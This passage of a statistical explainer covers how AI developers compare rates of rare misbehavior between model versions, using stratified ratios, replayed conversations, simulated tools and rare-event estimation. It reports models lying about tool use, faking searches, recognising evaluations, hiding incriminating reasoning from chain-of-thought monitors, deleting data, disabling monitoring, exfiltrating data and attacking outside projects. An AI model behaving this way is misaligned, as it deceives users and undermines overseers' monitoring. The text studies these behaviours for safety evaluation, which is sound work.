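| Language | The model and the grader may both perform differently | Many languages have very little traffic |
| Tool access | Some behaviors require a tool | The developer must record which tools were available, not which ones the model used |
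| Task cluster | It captures differences that product and account data miss | Automatic labels contain errors |

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for finding task clusters without people reading conversations. A model first extracts facets such as topic and language from each conversation. The system turns the topic descriptions into embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar texts close together, and groups them with k-means clustering. A model then names the groups, and the system arranges them in a hierarchy from a few dozen broad categories to thousands of narrow ones. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

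A developer would have to adapt Clio before using its clusters as strata. Clio summarizes whole conversations, including the model's replies, whereas strata should depend only on the user's first message. The developer should also cluster both periods together and then freeze the clusters, so that each label means the same thing for both versions. To protect privacy, Clio discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations. For a safety comparison, merging these small clusters into a leftover stratum would be better, since a rare behavior may concentrate in an unusual kind of request.

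Even a small rate of labeling errors can hide a real change. In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations, Clio recovered the correct broad category 94% of the time. Suppose a labeler has the same accuracy on the chat and agentic example and mislabels a random 6% of each stratum. More than a third of the old version's turns labeled agentic would then be chat, compared with only 16% of the new version's. The expected Mantel-Haenszel ratio would be about 1.02 instead of 0.80, so the errors would hide the whole improvement. Stratifying by product or account type avoids this problem because both come directly from the logs.

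### Too few strata or too many

If strata are too broad, the traffic mix can still differ between versions within each stratum, which leaves residual confounding. For example, the balance of coding and browser work may change within agentic traffic. Finer strata reduce this confounding but soon leave too little data in each stratum. Four products, three tiers, ten languages, two levels of tool access and 30 task clusters make 7,200 cells, but the running example has only 75 events.

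Cells without events don't affect a Mantel-Haenszel ratio. The method also ignores cells that contain traffic from only one version, which discards any events in them. *Analysis of multicenter clinical trials with very low event rates* warns that this exclusion can reduce power and cause bias when it removes many participants. Almost as much information is lost in cells where nearly all the traffic comes from one version. In the variance formula, each event has a weight of n₀n₁/N², which is 0.25 if both versions have equal exposure but 0.0099 if one version has 99% of the turns. About 25 events from such an unbalanced cell therefore provide as much information as one from a balanced cell.

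The developer can reasonably start with the variables most likely to matter and merge cells until each has enough turns from both versions. The developer should choose the merging rule before seeing the new version's events.

Partial pooling is an alternative to merging. Each stratum keeps its own estimate, but the estimate moves toward the average of similar strata, and it moves further when the stratum has less data. One simple version is

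estimated rate = (d + a × T) / (n + T)

where a is the average rate of the related strata, and T is the number of turns that the average counts for. Suppose that a is 8 per million and T is half a million turns, which corresponds to true stratum rates with a standard deviation of 4 per million. A stratum with two events in 100,000 turns has a raw rate of 20 per million and a pooled estimate of 10. A stratum with 20 events in 5 million turns barely moves, from 4.0 to 4.4.

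Applying this formula to each version separately can create a false change. Suppose a niche has a true rate of 20 per million under both versions, with 100,000 old turns and 5 million new ones. The pooled estimates would average 10 per million for the old version and about 19 for the new one, so the rate would appear to nearly double only because the number of turns differs. A better model gives each stratum one baseline rate shared by both versions and partially pools the rate ratios instead. Each stratum's estimated change then stays close to the typical change between versions unless its own data strongly support a different one.

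Partial pooling can also hide a real danger if one small stratum is much worse than its neighbors. The developer should read the events in small strata even when their pooled estimates look ordinary.

### Where adjustment fails

Traffic with no counterpart under the old version cannot enter the comparison. Suppose the release adds a browser tool, which brings another million turns and 24 events. The Mantel-Haenszel ratio remains 0.80 because the old version has no turns in that stratum, even though the tool accounts for 24 of the new version's 70 events. Reweighting cannot include this traffic either, because there are no old browser-tool turns to weight. The developer should report such traffic separately, with its own rate, and state what share of turns and events the adjusted ratio covers.

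The choice of mix can reduce this problem. Comparing the versions on the old mix requires the new version's rates only for kinds of requests that the old version also received, and most of those will still be arriving. The new mix may include kinds of requests that the old version never received, so its rates for them would be missing. Recorded traffic can therefore often support a full comparison only on the old mix, but that comparison does not cover the new kinds of use.

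When the rate ratio differs between strata, a single summary can mislead. Suppose the new version had produced 24 events in chat and 20 in agentic work, instead of 6 and 40. Its rate would be 3.2 times the old version's in chat but 0.4 times in agentic work. The standardized ratio would be 1.27 on the old mix and 0.77 on the new mix, and the Mantel-Haenszel ratio would be 1.02. Reporting "no change" based on the Mantel-Haenszel ratio would hide a large deterioration in chat and a large improvement in agentic work, so the developer should report the strata separately.

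A heterogeneity test compares the number of events observed in each stratum with the number expected if all strata shared one ratio. In this example, the chi-square statistic is about 19 with one degree of freedom, far more than chance would plausibly produce. IARC applies the test to coronary deaths among British doctors, where the ratio for smokers falls steadily with age, a pattern that the single ratio of 1.42 doesn't show.

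In data on smelter workers from the same chapter, the ratios varied widely across 13 strata, but the test gave a p-value of 0.37, so chance could explain the variation. When counts are as small as they are for rare behaviors, the test will often miss real differences between strata, so passing it is weak evidence that the strata share a common ratio.

None of these methods can adjust for a difference that nobody recorded. Suppose some users deliberately try to provoke the behavior, their rate is ten times everyone else's, and the logs do not identify them. If their share of every stratum rises from 2% to 5%, each stratum's rate rises by 23% with no change in the model. A new version that actually reduced the rate by 20% would then appear to reduce it by only 2%. If their share rose to about 15%, every stratum's rate would double with no change in the model. The developer can run this calculation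 for any suspected factor to see how large a shift would be needed to explain the result. Removing unrecorded differences requires a different design, in which both versions answer the same conversations or serve randomly assigned users.

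## Replaying the same conversations through both versions

If both versions answer the same conversations, the traffic mix can't differ between them, even in ways that nobody recorded. OpenAI does this with deployment simulation, which Williams and colleagues described in June 2026. The method replays recorded conversations up to a user's turn and has a candidate model write the next response.

### How deployment simulation works

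The procedure has five steps:

1. The researchers draw user turns at random from recent conversations with the deployed model. For each one they keep the prefix, meaning the conversation up to and including that user message, and discard everything after it.
2. The candidate model writes the next response in an environment built to resemble production.
3. An automated audit searches the responses for kinds of misbehavior that are not yet on the developer's list.
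4. The researchers add any new kinds to the list, freeze a grader prompt for each behavior and measure how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same graders on real traffic. They check whether the audit missed a new behavior, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction and how close the forecasts came.

The study looked at 20 behaviors in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It included only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out enterprise, API and Codex traffic and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts describe only part of what the models do.

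The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20, when the model was already in use. Nobody on the team looked at the production results until the next day.

### What shared conversations fix

The rate of model X on conversations recorded under model Y is

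r(X → Y) = Σ w_Y(h) × r_X(h)

where the sum runs over prefixes h, w_Y(h) is the share of Y's traffic that prefix h represents, and r_X(h) is the probability that X misbehaves when it answers h. If the old and new versions both answer Y's prefixes, this is a comparison at a fixed mix, with every prefix as its own stratum.

In the invented chat and agentic product, replaying the old traffic through both versions would give the correct ratio of 0.80 without the developer having to sort the traffic. If some users were secretly trying to provoke the behavior, both versions would receive the same provocations.

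Replay alone can't forecast next month's rate, because that rate also depends on next month's traffic. In the same example, the replay would have ranked the versions correctly but given the new version a rate of 1.16 per million, about half the 2.30 that users encountered. Williams and colleagues therefore describe their forecasts as conditional on the traffic they sampled. They drew prefixes from a long window and later concluded that the most recent weeks might have worked better, since rates often drift within a single deployment.

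The shared prefixes can also favor one version if the earlier replies in them affect the results. After the first turn, the new version has to continue a conversation in which the old version wrote the assistant's replies. A developer can check for this by replaying only opening messages, or by waiting until the new version has some traffic of its own and replaying both versions on that too. If the ratio is similar on both sets of prefixes, it probably matters little which version wrote the earlier replies.

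### How accurate the forecasts were

The simplest test of a forecast is whether it got the direction of a change right. Williams and colleagues used this test to compare simulation with OpenAI's deliberately difficult Challenging Prompts. In 13 cases, the production rate of a disallowed-content category changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between consecutive versions. Simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of them and Challenging Prompts in seven. Over all 27 cases, including the small changes, simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

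The two methods did equally well on eight of the 13 large changes, and only simulation was right on the other five. If each method were equally likely to be the right one when they differed, a method chosen in advance would be right all five times about 3% of the time (calculated from the published table). But three of the five changes are in extremism, where no version gave an unsafe answer to any of the Challenging Prompts, so the Challenging Prompts method predicted no change. Extremism also has the fewest production events of any category. Without it, simulation was right on nine of the ten remaining changes and Challenging Prompts on seven.

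Simulation also forecasts the rate itself. OpenAI puts the median error at a factor of 1.5, which means that a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically be forecast as 15 or 6.7. For GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the median error calculated from the published rates is about 1.5 both for simulation and for reusing GPT-5.2's production rates, which assumes that nothing changes.

The preregistered test supports the same conclusion. It scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count, and averaged the scores over the 20 categories. Simulation did better than the previous rate in 11 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). A few categories account for most of this result.

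| Behavior, per 100,000 turns | GPT-5.2, production | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Evaluation awareness | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first three forecasts are impressive because each behavior's rate changed by more than a factor of two and simulation came close to the new rate. The last three are poor. The worst is for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Its rate was forecast to fall by about 85%, which would have led a developer to expect a nearly solved problem, but it more than tripled.

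The score gives common behaviors more influence, so the large loss on fabricated facts cancels the large gain on lying about tools. Without that one loss, simulation would be ahead of the previous rate on average. The p-value of 0.66 is therefore only weak evidence that simulation is useless, but it doesn't support the claim that simulation beats the previous rate.

Williams and colleagues point out that simulation had a smaller error than a forecast of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. This result is less useful than it looks, because a developer learns which categories those are only after the release, and a forecast of no change is bound to do badly in categories selected because they changed.

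The second preregistered hypothesis was that simulation would forecast rates better than an estimate fitted to Challenging Prompts. The blind April forecasts supported it strongly (p = 0.006), but the researchers then found a mistake in how they had calculated the rival estimates. After they fixed it, simulation was ahead in six of nine categories instead of eight, and the p-value was 0.047. They do not treat this result as confirmatory because they had already seen the outcomes. They also found that GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts had been entered as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the previous-rate baseline look worse than it was. In the corrected analysis, the p-value for the comparison with that baseline rose from 0.20 to 0.66.

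### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the replay environment differs from production or because the old conversations differ from the new ones. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4's replay of its own conversations. The forecast's error is then a product of two ratios:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

In the first ratio on the right, the model and environment are the same and only the source of the conversations changes. In the second, the conversations come from the same deployment and only the environment changes. The two errors can partly cancel, so an accurate forecast does not prove that both are small.

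The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The calculator-hacking forecast was too low by a factor of 21, so the environment contributed a factor of at least eight (21 divided by 2.5). The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated responses with different software from that used in production, which they have since corrected.

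This is good news because engineers can fix an environment but can't sample next month's traffic. However, the paper cautions that its results don't show the method would still work after a sudden change in a model's capabilities.

A flawed simulation environment distorts a comparison less if the developer replays both versions in it. GPT-5.4's simulated harassment rate was 36.5 per 100,000 turns. Comparing that forecast with GPT-5.2's production rate of 56.0 suggests a 35% fall. But GPT-5.2's rate was also lower in simulation, at 37.6. The ratio of GPT-5.4's simulated rate to GPT-5.2's is 0.97, much closer to the production ratio of 1.13.

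The cancellation is far from complete. An environment with faulty tools, for instance, would distort the results more for a version that uses tools more. Across the nine disallowed-content categories, scaling the forecasts by GPT-5.2's simulation error would have cut the average error only from a factor of about 1.48 to 1.39 (geometric means, calculated from the published rates), and would have increased it in some categories. Still, a developer can replay the current model on its own traffic before a release to find behaviors whose known rates the simulation fails to reproduce, and should put little trust in forecasts for those behaviors.

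### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers have no access to production logs, so OpenAI tested the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new final response to 100,000 of these conversations. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when Williams and colleagues used recent production data.

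WildChat also gives every version the same prompts, but it identified the better of two models only 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using the same conversations for both versions makes the comparison fair on those conversations, but the result may not carry over if they are unlike current use.

Sheahan and Carroll found that the errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviors most connected to agentic work than for the rest. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user turns, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. WildChat worked better for some model-specific faults. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at about the rate seen in production, although the conversations are older than the behavior.

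Public prompts also let researchers compare models from different developers. Sheahan and Carroll collected responses to 10,000 WildChat prompts from 15 models made by four companies, and asked GPT-5.4 whether each response contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models with synthetic conversations, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models. They got nearly the same order with o3 as the judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. OpenAI also can't compare its estimates with another company's production rates, which is the check that makes the other results informative. Williams and colleagues encourage other developers to test public datasets against their own traffic.

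### Simulating an agent's tools

Replay is harder for agents. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one turn, and each result depends on files, servers and network connections that have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model live access would also be dangerous, since it could delete real data or leak secrets.

OpenAI's solution is to have another language model invent the tool results. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 Codex tasks from OpenAI employees. They gave the simulator four kinds of help:

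- the original conversation, so that an identical call could get an identical result, including any failure
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, OpenAI showed a judge model a real continuation and a simulated one and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no help and 49.5% when it had all four kinds of help, where 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell them apart. As a second check, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's own tasks with GPT-5.4 and got misalignment rates similar to the real ones. It describes the match as "just about, within error bars".

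The original conversation is less useful when the new model approaches the task differently, because the simulator then has no recorded results to copy. Simulated tools may therefore be least realistic where the two versions' behavior differs most.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses this method to compare two model versions. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI had both it and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, write the final turn of 54,218 internal Codex tasks with simulated tools. A monitor rated the severity of each turn from 0 to 4. Level 3 means misaligned behavior that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system.

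Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above and Sol received 73, a ratio of 0.47. If the counts were independent, the standard error of the log ratio would be 0.21, and the 95% interval for the ratio would run from 0.31 to 0.70 (calculated). A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

The counts are not independent, though, because both models worked on the same tasks. Let a be the number of tasks flagged for both models, b the number flagged only for Sol and c the number flagged only for Astra. The standard error is then approximately

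√[(b + c) / ((a + b)(a + c))]

Tasks that trigger the behavior in both models don't show which model is worse, so they drop out of the numerator. OpenAI reports the totals but not the overlap, though the interval can be calculated for several possible overlaps.

| Tasks flagged for both | Only for Sol | Only for Astra | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73 | 34 | 0.31 to 0.70 |
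| 10 | 63 | 24 | 0.32 to 0.67 |
| 20 | 53 | 14 | 0.34 to 0.64 |
| 30 | 43 | 4 | 0.36 to 0.61 |

Pairing leaves the estimate at 0.47 and narrows the interval, but the narrowing is large only if the models fail on mostly the same tasks. Repeated tasks from the same engineer or project would widen the interval again. With a design effect of 2 and no overlap between the models' failures, the interval would run from 0.26 to 0.83.

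If half of the old version's events recurred when the new version answered the same prompts, detecting a doubling from one to two events per million turns would take about 11 million shared prompts, instead of 18 million turns per version without pairing. If only 1% recurred, pairing would save almost nothing. A developer can estimate the overlap by running the old version twice on the same prompts, if it produces enough events.

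The card's appendix reports a similar test of GPT-6 Sol, released later in September 2026. GPT-6 Sol received 42 high-severity flags on 50,319 tasks, compared with 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The ratio is 0.64, with an interval of 0.43 to 0.94 if the counts are independent. This is also an improvement, but the evidence is much weaker.

These figures count flags, and the monitor relies on the model's chain of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's severe actions, the true rates would be equal only if it caught 42% of Astra's. A drop that large seems unlikely for severity 3, because OpenAI's tests indicate that a monitor can recognize many highly destructive actions without reading the reasoning. A smaller drop could still explain part of the gap.

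The models may also have recognized that they were in a simulation. This was hardly a concern in the ChatGPT replays. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations. In the Codex replays, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. The realism judge judged Astra's simulated work to be real 42.6% of the time, somewhat short of 50%.

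OpenAI repeated the comparison on tasks where neither model's text expressed such a suspicion, and Astra still had about 57% fewer high-severity flags. This makes expressed suspicion a less likely explanation for the result. But selecting tasks by what the models wrote can bias the comparison, and the filter misses any suspicion that doesn't appear in the text. The problem appears to be growing, since OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and similar performance on most alignment evaluations.

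An overall improvement can also hide a decline in one area. Astra had more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, and GPT-6 Sol had more for exfiltration (moving data somewhere it should not go). OpenAI treats the results mainly as evidence about its internal use of the models, because outside users use them for different work.

### Limits of replay

Deployment simulation replays a single turn. If a new version flatters a user slightly more in each reply, the harm may appear only after twenty replies. A replay that starts from the old version's conversation leaves out the new version's earlier replies and their effect on the user. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments. However, their forecast for emotional reliance, where such a gradual effect is plausible, was too low by a factor of three.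 The published figures don't establish whether simulating only one turn caused the error.

Replay also can't reveal behavior in situations that the recorded conversations don't contain. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra very hard simulated cybersecurity challenges, with internet access apparently left on by accident. According to the Astra system card, the model acted maliciously, for example by attacking outside open-source projects, in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in two of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Ordinary coding tasks rarely create that situation, so Astra could behave well in a replay of those tasks and still be dangerous in challenges like these.

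The last limit is the number of replays. Neither Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol received a severity-4 flag, the level for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, zero flags in 54,218 tasks rules out only flag rates above about 55 per million. Without help from pairing, a one-in-a-million behavior requires 18 million replays per version, roughly 26 times the number of conversations in OpenAI's largest production sample. Unlike with live traffic, the developer can concentrate replays on the conversations most likely to cause trouble, as long as they correct for the skewed sample afterwards.

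## Estimating rates too low to count

If a behavior occurs once per million turns, a million replays of each version produce about one event apiece, far too few to compare. A developer who can't run 18 million replays per version can instead replay more of the prompts likely to trigger the behavior, sample responses from a deliberately less safe model, or extrapolate from prompts on which the behavior is merely unlikely. These methods need far fewer responses than direct counting, but each depends on an assumption about cases the developer has barely sampled.

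### Oversampling risky prompts

Suppose a cheap classifier marks 1% of recorded prompts as risky, and 90% of the old version's events occur on those prompts. The old version then has a rate of 90 per million on risky prompts and 0.1 per million on ordinary ones, or 1.0 per million overall. The developer can replay risky prompts more often and correct for it with

estimated rate = (1/M) × Σ y/π

where M is the number of recorded prompts, y is 1 if the response to a replayed prompt shows the behavior and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability with which the developer selected that prompt. Unlike the weights that correct for a changed traffic mix, these weights contain no estimation error, because the developer set the selection probabilities. With two strata, this is the formula for a standardized rate, Σ W × d/n, where W is again a stratum's share of traffic and n now counts its replays.

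This is how a budget of a million replays might work out for the old version:

| Stratum | Share of traffic | Replays | Expected events | Amount each event adds to the estimated rate, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 1% | 900,000 | 81 | 0.011 |
| Ordinary | 99% | 100,000 | 0.01 | 9.9 |

In about 99 runs out of 100, no ordinary prompt triggers the behavior and the estimate is close to 0.9 per million. In the other run, one ordinary prompt triggers it and the estimate rises to about 10.8 per million. If that happens in the new version's run when nothing has changed, the estimated rate ratio is 12.

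The estimate is right on average, but its variance is almost the same as for a simple random sample of a million prompts, and 99% of it comes from the ordinary stratum. The variance is lowest when the number of replays in each stratum is proportional to W × √r, where r is the stratum's rate. Here that means running about 77% of the replays on ordinary prompts, which cuts the variance to a sixth.

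The saving is much larger if the developer tests only for a change in behavior on risky prompts. Detecting a doubling there, from 90 to 180 events per million, takes about 200,000 replays per version, though the developer must run the classifier on 20 million recorded prompts to find that many risky ones. Risky prompts produced 90% of the old version's events but may produce a much smaller share of the new version's. For example, a new kind of failure that occurs once per million ordinary prompts would roughly double the overall rate, but the 100,000 ordinary replays would have only about a 10% chance of containing one.

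Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, apply the same correction to artificial inputs. They draw inputs x from a distribution q that makes the behavior more likely, and weight each event by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the input's probability under the original distribution. In their tests, the rare event was a small model ranking one particular token as the most likely next token. The true probabilities, measured with about 4.3 billion samples, ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. With 65,536 model calls, methods that searched for triggering inputs were more accurate than methods that fitted a distribution to the model's internal activations or outputs and extrapolated, and both kinds were more accurate than naive sampling.

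A search like this fails if it never finds a triggering input. Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that it often returns an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens. They instead use multilevel splitting, which can break a one-in-a-million event into six successive steps, each with a probability of one in ten. At each step, the method keeps the samples closest to the event, copies them and varies the copies. It varies internal activations rather than text, so it doesn't need an actual triggering prompt. Its estimates were usually less biased than those of the best earlier activation method, whose estimates tended to be too high.

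For a single model, overestimating the rate may be safer than underestimating it. When comparing two models, the ratio of their estimated rates is accurate only if both estimates are off by the same factor, and it is useless if either estimate is zero.

### Importance sampling over responses

Choosing risky prompts does not help much if even the riskiest ones rarely produce the behavior. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, keep the prompt fixed and change the model that answers it. They draw k responses from a proposal model q, which misbehaves more often than the target model p, and compute

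estimated probability = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x | c)/q(x | c)

where c is the prompt, x is a response, and h(x) is 1 if a judge model labels the response harmful. Suppose that a particular harmful response has a probability of one in a million under the target and one in ten under the proposal. A thousand samples will contain it about 100 times, each with a weight of 1/100,000, and the estimate comes out at one in a million.

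Angell and colleagues build the proposal by comparing the target's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests, then partly removing the direction that separates them. This steering weakens the model's refusals. Stronger steering yields more harmful responses, but they are less like the target's own, so the weights become more uneven. The researchers therefore blend the steered model with the target, or switch to the target after the first few tokens, and tune these settings on a tenth of the prompts.

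They tested the method on five open-weight models and 313 harmful requests. For most requests, estimates from 1,000 weighted samples agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones. They also estimated rates of sycophancy and hallucination for two models, and reported that the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall. If a twentyfold reduction carried over to production traffic, each version would need 900,000 replays instead of 18 million.

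A benchmark of 10,000 samples cannot confirm probabilities far below one in 10,000, so the method's accuracy at one in a million is unknown, and one published estimate is as low as five in a trillion. The paper also used fixed sets of prompts that were likely to cause trouble, and left realistic traffic, reasoning models and multi-turn conversations to future work.

The proposal must also be able to produce every harmful response that the target can. Blending in the target guarantees this, but a finite sample can still miss some of those responses. Suppose the target gives two kinds of harmful response, each with a probability of 0.5 per million. The proposal gives the first kind half the time and the second once per 100,000 responses. With 1,000 samples, the estimate will be about 0.5 per million, half the true rate, 99% of the time. If the second kind appears, the estimate jumps to about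 50 per million. Weakening refusals makes a model more likely to answer dangerous questions, but it may do little to make an agent delete files. If so, a new fault of that sort in a new version would leave the estimated rate unchanged.

Even without such a fault, comparing models on a few samples can mislead. When Angell and colleagues took each model's single most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. Over 10,000 samples per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%, and the models' ranking changed after about 1,000 samples. Rewording a request can also change the rate. For one request, the most harmful of 25 ordinary rewordings raised Qwen's estimated probability of a harmful answer from 0.02% to 45%. A ratio based on a few fixed prompts may therefore not hold when the same requests are worded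 differently.

A developer with access to both versions could estimate both rates from the same sampled responses by calculating each response's probability under each version. The judge would label each response once, so it could not treat the versions differently. Half of the responses should come from a proposal built from the new version, because one built from the old version might almost never produce a fault that only the new version has.

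#### A claimed saving of 30 times

In a 2026 forum post, *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri report a larger saving. They blend the next-token scores of Qwen 3 4B with those of a variant whose refusals have been disabled. As the original model's share of the blend rises, the logarithm of the harmful compliance rate falls roughly along a straight line. They measure the rate at blends where compliance is fairly common, then extend the line to estimate the original model's rate.

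The figure of 30 comes from a sorting test. Pernice and Aranguri took harmful prompts on which the model had not complied in 100 attempts, and checked how well each method separated those with at least one compliance in 100,000 attempts from those with none. Their method sorted the prompts as well as naive sampling did with up to 30 times as many attempts. But a method that overestimated every rate tenfold would get the same score, so the test does not show how accurate the rates are. When comparing two versions' rates, an error of only 0.3 in the base-10 logarithm of one rate would look like a doubling between versions.

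The method also beat importance sampling, but in that comparison Pernice and Aranguri used the fully disabled variant as the proposal, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues consider crucial. They tested the method on one small model, and it requires a less safe variant of that model. They also note that the straight line is an empirical pattern that may not hold elsewhere. A developer would have to check it separately for each version, because a bend in one version's line would distort the ratio.

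### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A prompt can be risky even if no sampled response to it has shown the behavior. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the probability that a sampled response to it shows the behavior. The behavior rate over all traffic is the average of this probability over prompts, and a few very risky prompts can account for most of the rate.

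To forecast how risky the worst prompts in a large deployment will be, they convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set and extend it. The score that one prompt in n exceeds is then −(log n + b)/a.

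Consider an invented evaluation of 1,000 prompts in which the score rises by 0.5 for each tenfold increase in rarity.

| Rarity of the prompt | Score | Elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.5 | 5 per million | Evaluation |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.0 | 620 per million | Evaluation |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% | Forecast |
| 1 in a million | −0.5 | 19% | Forecast |

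If the line holds for all prompts, the overall behavior rate is about 6 per million, and almost nine tenths of it comes from prompts rarer than one in 1,000, which the evaluation probably did not include. The slope is also uncertain, since chance alone typically shifts a slope fitted to ten scores by a third or more. In this example, an error of a third changes the estimated rate by a factor of about two, the same size as the change the developer wants to detect. Using the same prompts for both versions should cancel part of this error.

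#### How large the forecast errors were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's Claude models. To test misuse, they generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little compute to measure. To test misaligned actions, they wrote 100,000 system prompts and measured how often the model chose a power-seeking, self-preserving or self-exfiltrating option in multiple-choice questions. They typically used evaluations of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast results for 10,000 to 90,000.

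The table converts the paper's average errors, which it gives as base-10 logarithms, into factors.

| Forecast | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Highest probability of a fixed harmful sentence | Factor of 50 |
| Share of prompts with a keyword probability above a threshold | Factor of 6 to 7 |
| Probability of at least one harmful sentence in the whole deployment | Factor of 20 |
| Highest probability of useful harmful instructions, from sampled responses | Factor of 1.5 |
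| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | Factor of 1.15 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | Factor of 11 |

The two smallest errors are less impressive than they look, because the highest probabilities in those tests were often large, and a forecast can't be off by a large factor when both it and the true value are close to 1. The forecasts of how many prompts cause trouble matter more for estimating a behavior rate, and their errors are much larger than a factor of two. Forecasts from fitting a normal distribution to all the scores were still far worse, typically wrong by a factor of 2,000 or more.

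Jones and colleagues mostly avoided sampling full responses because it takes a lot of compute. To cover full responses, Angell and colleagues used their importance sampling estimates as elicitation probabilities. They split 7,725 reworded requests at random, and the estimates for 30% of them predicted the worst-case risk among the rest well. But a random split generally puts rewordings of the same request on both sides, so this test provides little evidence about kinds of request that the evaluation lacks.

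#### Over-prediction and missed failure modes

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) separates the error of the Jones forecast into three main parts. The first is noise from ranking the evaluation scores. The method assumes that about one prompt in 1,000 would exceed the highest of 1,000 scores, but on average, measured on a logarithmic scale, fewer would. The scores therefore seem to climb too quickly as prompts get rarer, and the forecast tends to be too high. In the invented example, the forecast would overestimate the highest risk in a deployment of 10,000 prompts by a factor of about two on average.

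The second part comes from curvature. A straight line over-predicts if scores climb more slowly among rarer prompts and under-predicts if they climb faster. The third part arises when the evaluation set lacks a rare kind of prompt with a high failure rate. If one in 100,000 prompts is of this kind, an evaluation of 10,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of a million will almost certainly contain some. The line then describes only the safer prompts, and the forecast can be far too low.

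*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, an earlier version of the paper, describes over-prediction as typical. The results of Jones and colleagues fit this, since only 34% of their forecasts of the highest probability were too low. The newer version reports tests of eleven models on toxic prompts from WildChat, which measured the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. With 44 evaluation prompts, the forecast was too low for every model, by factors of 5 to 246 at the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst. On larger WildChat samples, however, the average forecast was too high for four of five other measures, including response length and toxicity. A developer therefore cannot assume that a forecast will be too high if it is wrong without testing it on the behavior in question.

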